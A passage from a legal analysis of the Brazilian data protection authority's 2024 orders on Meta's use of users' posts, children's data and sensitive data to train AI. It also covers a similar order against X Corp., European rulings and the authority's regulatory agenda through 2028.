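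Opting out was harder for people without accounts. Meta's policy mentioned requests about personal information obtained from third parties, but non-users would not come across the Instagram menus and usually would not know that a friend had posted a photo of them. The friend's failure to opt out is not evidence of what the other people in the photo want.

Idec thought an opt-out was the wrong mechanism and wanted Meta to obtain consent first. The ANPD suspended the training but did not decide that consent was the only possible legal basis.

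### Children and adolescents

Wimmer's vote relies on the guide most directly when discussing children's data, citing its three criteria for justifying the processing of such data. Meta's policy included no explanation of how AI training would benefit children or adolescents and no measures to reduce the risks to them. In Europe, by contrast, Meta had announced that it would not use minors' data.

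If nobody can show that a general-purpose model has a special benefit for children, the guide treats that as a reason to leave their data out, because an inconclusive test rules out legitimate interest for minors. Excluding teenagers' accounts would not remove all of this data, since parents post pictures of their children on their own accounts. Lima and Augustini draw attention to this habit, known as "sharenting", and Idec cited a June 2024 Human Rights Watch report on the use of Brazilian children's photos to train AI.

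Commentators disagree about what the ANPD required for children's data. Lima and Augustini read the vote as requiring specific consent from a parent or guardian. Future of Privacy Forum writes that the LGPD permits legitimate interest as a basis for processing children's data if the processing is in the child's best interest. The second reading fits the ANPD's 2023 interpretive statement, and Wimmer would have had little reason to cite criteria for a balancing test if consent were the only basis allowed.

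According to Data Privacy Brasil's *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024), the ANPD concluded that training AI is not in children's best interest. Future of Privacy Forum describes a narrower finding, that Meta had failed to show that it was. The difference matters to other companies because they could overcome the narrower finding with better evidence, while the broader one would rule out using children's data for training under any legal basis.

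### The dispute over innovation

Data Privacy Brasil welcomed the order as legally well founded and an important precedent. The organisation considered it a substantial violation in itself to use people's social media data for a completely different purpose without clear, broad and specific notice.

Meta called the order a "setback for innovation" that would delay the benefits of AI, according to BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil Over User Data*. Its policy already contained its legal defence, which was that the training served the legitimate interests of Meta, its users and others, and that people had a right to object. The ANPD's findings address both claims. Asserting an interest does not complete the balancing test, and the eight steps made the right to object hard to use.

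Padua shares Meta's concern about the order's downsides. He thinks it probably did little to protect Brazilians and gave Meta an incentive to halt the launch of generative AI features in the country. He also notes that Meta cited similar decisions in Europe as its reason for withholding AI tools there. Such a delay is a loss to people who wanted the features. But the order barred Meta only from training on personal data under the new policy, so Meta could still offer Brazilians a model trained on other data. Meta itself chose to hold back the features, and doing so also put pressure on the regulator.

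## The safeguards that let training resume and the question left open

Soon after the suspension, Meta asked the ANPD to lift it or at least allow more time to certify that the training had stopped. On 10 July 2024, the board adopted Vote 19/2024, an opinion by Joacil Rael. It kept the suspension in place but gave Meta more time.

### Promises without dates

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the board considered the safeguards Meta intended to introduce but found that Meta had given no date for introducing them and no evidence that they were already working. This was a sensible reason to refuse, because a preventive measure deals with a present risk, and a better objection form planned for later does nothing for a person whose photos Meta uses before then. The board told Meta to submit a work plan with a timetable, and it postponed any decision on lifting the suspension until it received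 one.

Meta originally had five working days to certify that it had stopped. The board accepted that confirming a complete stop in that time was "technically unfeasible". Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records an extension of five working days. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Meta also got five more working days to submit its compliance plan.

The decision did not explain why the original deadline was unfeasible. An explanation would have been useful because a company that needs more than a week to confirm that it has stopped using certain data may have copied the data into several datasets, or may just have needed time for the paperwork.

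### The compliance plan

On 30 August the board approved Meta's plan and lifted the general suspension. The Future of Privacy Forum and Digital Policy Alert report these commitments:

- Meta would notify Facebook and Instagram users by email and in the apps at least 30 days before the new processing began.
- It would put more precise information about AI training in its privacy notice and in banners on its privacy page.
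- It would give users and non-users a link to the objection form, which they could reach in fewer clicks.
- It would pseudonymise data in the pre-training phase, which roughly means separating the data from people's identities before the model learns from them.
- It would adopt security measures against attempts to re-identify people.
- It would not train on the data of people under 18.

Reuters reported that Meta began sending the notices on 3 September. The notice period was 30 days, so Meta could not start training on even the first recipients' data until early October.

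The decision does not describe the full plan, so outsiders know little about the technical safeguards beyond their names. The board was more lenient about evidence than it had been in July. Meta now had a timetable for the notices, but it still had to give the ANPD proof of its security measures and internal controls.

### Notice, objection and children's data

The plan largely answers the July complaint about transparency, at least for users, because they would receive the new notices before training began. The shorter route also answers the complaint about the eight steps. However, the board seems to have accepted "fewer clicks" and set no standard that another company could follow, so it is unclear how short the route must be. The Future of Privacy Forum does not mention whether people still had to give a reason for objecting, which had been the other obstacle.

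The plan helps non-users less than account holders. It gives them a link to the form, which makes objecting easier, but it does much less to let them know they need to object, because the emails and app notifications go to people with accounts.

The board kept the ban in place for minors. That avoids deciding whether training can be in a child's best interest, but the scope of the ban is uncertain. Digital Policy Alert describes a commitment not to use data "from accounts of minors", while the Future of Privacy Forum describes an exclusion covering the data of anyone under 18. If a father posts a photo of his six-year-old daughter, Meta can train on it under the first version but not the second.

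The broader version fits the July reasoning better, since a child's interests do not depend on whose account holds the photo. It also fits the ANPD's later description. Mendes, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) write in *3º Relatório de Ciclo de Monitoramento*, a review of inspections from July 2023 to June 2025, that preventive measures stopped the use of children's and adolescents' data to train generative models.

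It is much harder to carry out, though. Meta knows the age that account holders declare, but it would have to analyse the images to find children in adults' photos, and some ways of doing that could create biometric data. The decision does not specify what Meta must do to comply.

### Sensitive posts and old posts

If the LGPD doesn't allow legitimate interest as a basis for using sensitive data, such as a post about someone's diagnosis, telling the author 30 days in advance doesn't provide another legal basis. The author's failure to object doesn't provide one either, because article 11 requires consent to be specific and separate. Filtering out sensitive posts would have addressed the problem, but the reported commitments don't include this.

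Meta's best argument would be that pseudonymisation, by removing identifiers, breaks the link between the data and a person. The LGPD defines sensitive data as data on health, religion and so on "when linked to a natural person". Meta could add that pseudonymised training is less likely to cause harm, since the possibility of harm is also a condition of article 11, § 1.

The argument has two weaknesses. Article 13 of the LGPD defines pseudonymised data as data that the controller can still link to a person using additional information it keeps separately. Such data therefore remain personal data, and Meta would have the original posts on its platforms. Removing a name also leaves revealing details in the text. A post by the only pharmacist in a small town about starting dialysis identifies its author to anyone who lives there. If the post states the diagnosis outright, it is health data from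 the moment Meta collects it, before any pseudonymisation.

Pseudonymisation and protection against re-identification make it less likely that a model will repeat somebody's name next to a private fact, and they count in the third phase of the guide's balancing test. They reduce the harm from processing that already has a legal basis, but they can't provide that basis.

The plan does more for old posts, but it doesn't fully answer the July objection. A person who posted in 2012 can now learn of the training and refuse, and under the guide an effective way to refuse counts in the controller's favour. This works for people who still use their accounts, but works badly for someone who stopped logging in years ago and registered with an email address that no longer exists. Such people also had the least reason to expect that their posts would be used to train AI. Meta could have limited the training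 to posts made after the notice or left out dormant accounts, but the reported commitments include neither limit.

The plan also barely addresses necessity. Excluding minors and people who object makes the dataset smaller, but the reported reasoning doesn't explain why Meta needs all the remaining posts.

### Why the order could end without a ruling

The board could lift the suspension with these points unresolved because it was deciding only whether the revised plan removed the risk of harm it had identified in July, not whether the training was lawful. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the ANPD expressly left open whether legitimate interest is a valid basis for AI training. The ANPD would examine that question in its inspection, along with evidence on whether Meta's safeguards dealt with the risks, including those to sensitive data.

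The August decision did not approve legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training. A developer that copies Meta's plan has some reason to think the ANPD won't issue an urgent order to stop its training, but no assurance that the ANPD will find the training lawful.

The two decisions are in some tension. In July, the difficulty of undoing training was a reason to stop it at once. It was just as difficult in August, and if the ANPD eventually ruled against Meta, the models would already have been trained on the data. The board's change of position makes sense if it mainly feared the exposure of private information, which the safeguards reduce, but it makes less sense for people who object to their data being used for training at all.

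The board also did not address data that Meta had already used. The new policy had been in force for six days when the ANPD suspended it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it remained unclear whether Meta had trained on public accounts before the suspension, whether the material included sensitive or children's data, and what would happen to that material. The August conditions cover future processing, so the required 30 days' notice does not help anyone whose posts were already used to train a model.

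### The order to X Corp.

The ANPD soon faced a similar case. X Corp., which runs the social network X, changed its privacy policy effective 15 November 2024 so it could train its AI system, Grok, on users' posts. The ANPD told the public news agency Agência Brasil (2024) that it had been investigating X's AI training since July.

In December it issued Despacho Decisório 29/2024. Digital Policy Alert dates the order to Friday 13 December, while Campos Thomaz Advogados' *Newsletter (#001/2025) on Privacy and Data Protection* (2025) gives Monday 16 December, so one may be the signature date and the other the publication date.

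The fullest account is a summary by Brownpipe, which ChatGPT drafted and a person reviewed, so its details deserve some caution. According to the summary, the ANPD objected that X's terms of use let the company use content "for any purpose". X had to define its purposes and explain how the processing affected people's privacy. It also had to exclude data from private accounts and private messages, and to stop using the data of under-18s in Brazil.

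X had five days to comply with the ban on minors' data, or five business days according to Campos Thomaz Advogados. It had to switch off the data-sharing option for minors' accounts and prove that it had stopped processing their data, through technical evidence or a declaration signed by its legal representatives. MLex's *Brazil's ANPD orders X to stop processing minors' data* (2024) adds that X had to clarify whether its privacy impact assessments applied to Brazil. As a global company, X might have prepared them with another country's law in mind.

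The objection to "for any purpose" is consistent with the ANPD's 2021 position on WhatsApp's "improving services". It is easier to defend than most of the July reasoning against Meta, because a controller can't weigh a purpose against people's rights without first choosing one. Excluding private accounts fits the guide's treatment of expectations, since a person who approves each follower has shown who they intend to read their posts.

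Sensitive data play a much smaller part. Brownpipe mentions protecting them as a general concern but lists no specific measure for it. Yet people on X often argue about politics and religion, and the inspection staff's broad view in the Meta case, that bulk posts are "immediately" sensitive, would apply to X at least as strongly. None of these accounts reports a suspension of training on adults' public posts.

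The two cases suggest a working standard of specific purposes, clear notice, a usable way to refuse and no data from minors. The ANPD has not announced such a standard, and the standard would not resolve the problem of sensitive data.

### The European comparison

European institutions have gone further on the points the ANPD left open. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted that a developer can rely on legitimate interest to train a model if it passes a three-step test much like the ANPD's. It added that regulators may respond to unlawful training by ordering the erasure of the data or even the model, but the opinion did not cover sensitive data. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne addressed such data in May 2025, when it refused a German consumer association's request for an injunction against Meta's training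 on adults' public posts. After a summary review, the court accepted legitimate interest. For users' own posts, it relied on a rule that lifts the EU's ban on processing sensitive data that people have manifestly made public themselves. For sensitive data about third parties, it read the ban as applying only once the person concerned asks for removal. A Brazilian court would struggle to follow the reasoning on users' own posts because article 11 of the LGPD has no exception for sensitive data that people have made public. It could borrow the interpretation on third parties, but little in the text of article 11 supports it.

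### The inspection after August 2024

The Meta inspection continued after the suspension ended. Idec and Instituto Alana, a children's rights organisation, asked to take part, and the ANPD's inspection staff responded with a technical note in March 2025. Idec's request raised a question of fairness because Idec had filed a complaint about the conduct under inspection. The staff saw no obstacle, because such participants supply information but are not parties to the case, and the company can reply to what they submit.

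The proposed terms for joining are narrow. No organisation has a right to join, and any that the ANPD admits can normally make only one submission, within 40 working days, and see only the public documents. It cannot see trade secrets, which could make it hard for Idec or Alana to test Meta's claims about pseudonymisation. The note set these criteria without deciding either request.

Later in 2025, Mendes and colleagues listed the Meta case among 35 inspections that the ANPD had opened in the two years to June 2025. No final decision was known as of early December 2026, but the inspection may have ended anyway, since the ANPD can close a file without ruling on the main legal question. In August 2025, for example, it closed its monitoring of Threads, another Meta platform, because it had received no complaints about the platform, although monitoring is a lighter procedure than an inspection.

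The compliance plan does not rule out a penalty either. In August 2026 the ANPD (2026) fined TikTok R$153.7 million over children's and adolescents' data, although TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had also committed to a compliance plan. Since the LGPD caps an ordinary fine at R$50 million per infraction, the total suggests at least four infractions. One ANPD inspection of ByteDance had a 2021 file number. If the fine resulted from that inspection, a wait of several years for a result in the Meta case would not be unusual.

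In November 2026, Observador's *Justiça brasileira proíbe Meta de utilizar conteúdos da imprensa para treinar IA* (2026) reported that a Brazilian court had barred Meta, in a separate dispute, from training AI on press content. The president of the national newspaper association welcomed the ruling as a limit on the abuse of economic power. The ruling concerns publishers' material, so it doesn't settle which legal basis covers users' posts.

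### Rules and priorities for 2025–2028

The ANPD could also answer the question through regulation. In 2024 it held a public consultation on AI and automated decisions, and the first of its 15 questions was how training on massive quantities of personal data could be compatible with the principle of necessity. Necessity is the part of the balancing test on which the Meta decisions give the least guidance. The ANPD's note on the replies (2026) sets out where contributors agreed and disagreed but does not adopt a rule.

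AI was also an item on the ANPD's regulatory agenda for 2025–2026. In a note proposing the next agenda, the ANPD (2026) reported that by mid-2026 it had completed one of the 19 items and had not yet started one other. The AI item was among the 17 still under way. A 2025 law on protecting children online had added three items to the agenda by giving the ANPD new duties.

For 2027–2028, the ANPD's advisory council proposed work on legitimate interest and consent, and rules for personal data throughout the life of an AI system, including training. It also raised web scraping. The note lists AI, consent and pseudonymisation, but not legitimate interest, among the areas where the council's proposals matched the ANPD's priorities. The note also covers two topics that concern how systems affect people once in use: bias in automated processing, which came from the ANPD's analysis of how the LGPD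 is applied, and the right to have automated decisions reviewed, which came from the 2024 consultation.

The inspection department asked for criteria for anonymisation and pseudonymisation. Two years earlier, the board had accepted pseudonymisation as one of the safeguards that let Meta resume training.

The ANPD's inspectors have continued to look at AI. A technical note by the ANPD (2025) proposed AI and emerging technologies as one of four priority themes for 2026–2027. Early in 2026, staff examined possible breaches of the LGPD by Grok, according to another note by the ANPD (2026). Later that year, the ANPD (2026) planned to question app stores about apps that generate intimate images of real people.

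The proposed agenda does not guarantee a quick answer either. Under the ANPD's draft resolution, publishing an impact analysis counts as a target in itself, so the ANPD can meet a deadline for an item before any rule exists. According to the note, the ANPD will consider omitted proposals, which may include the one on legitimate interest, when it prepares later agendas.
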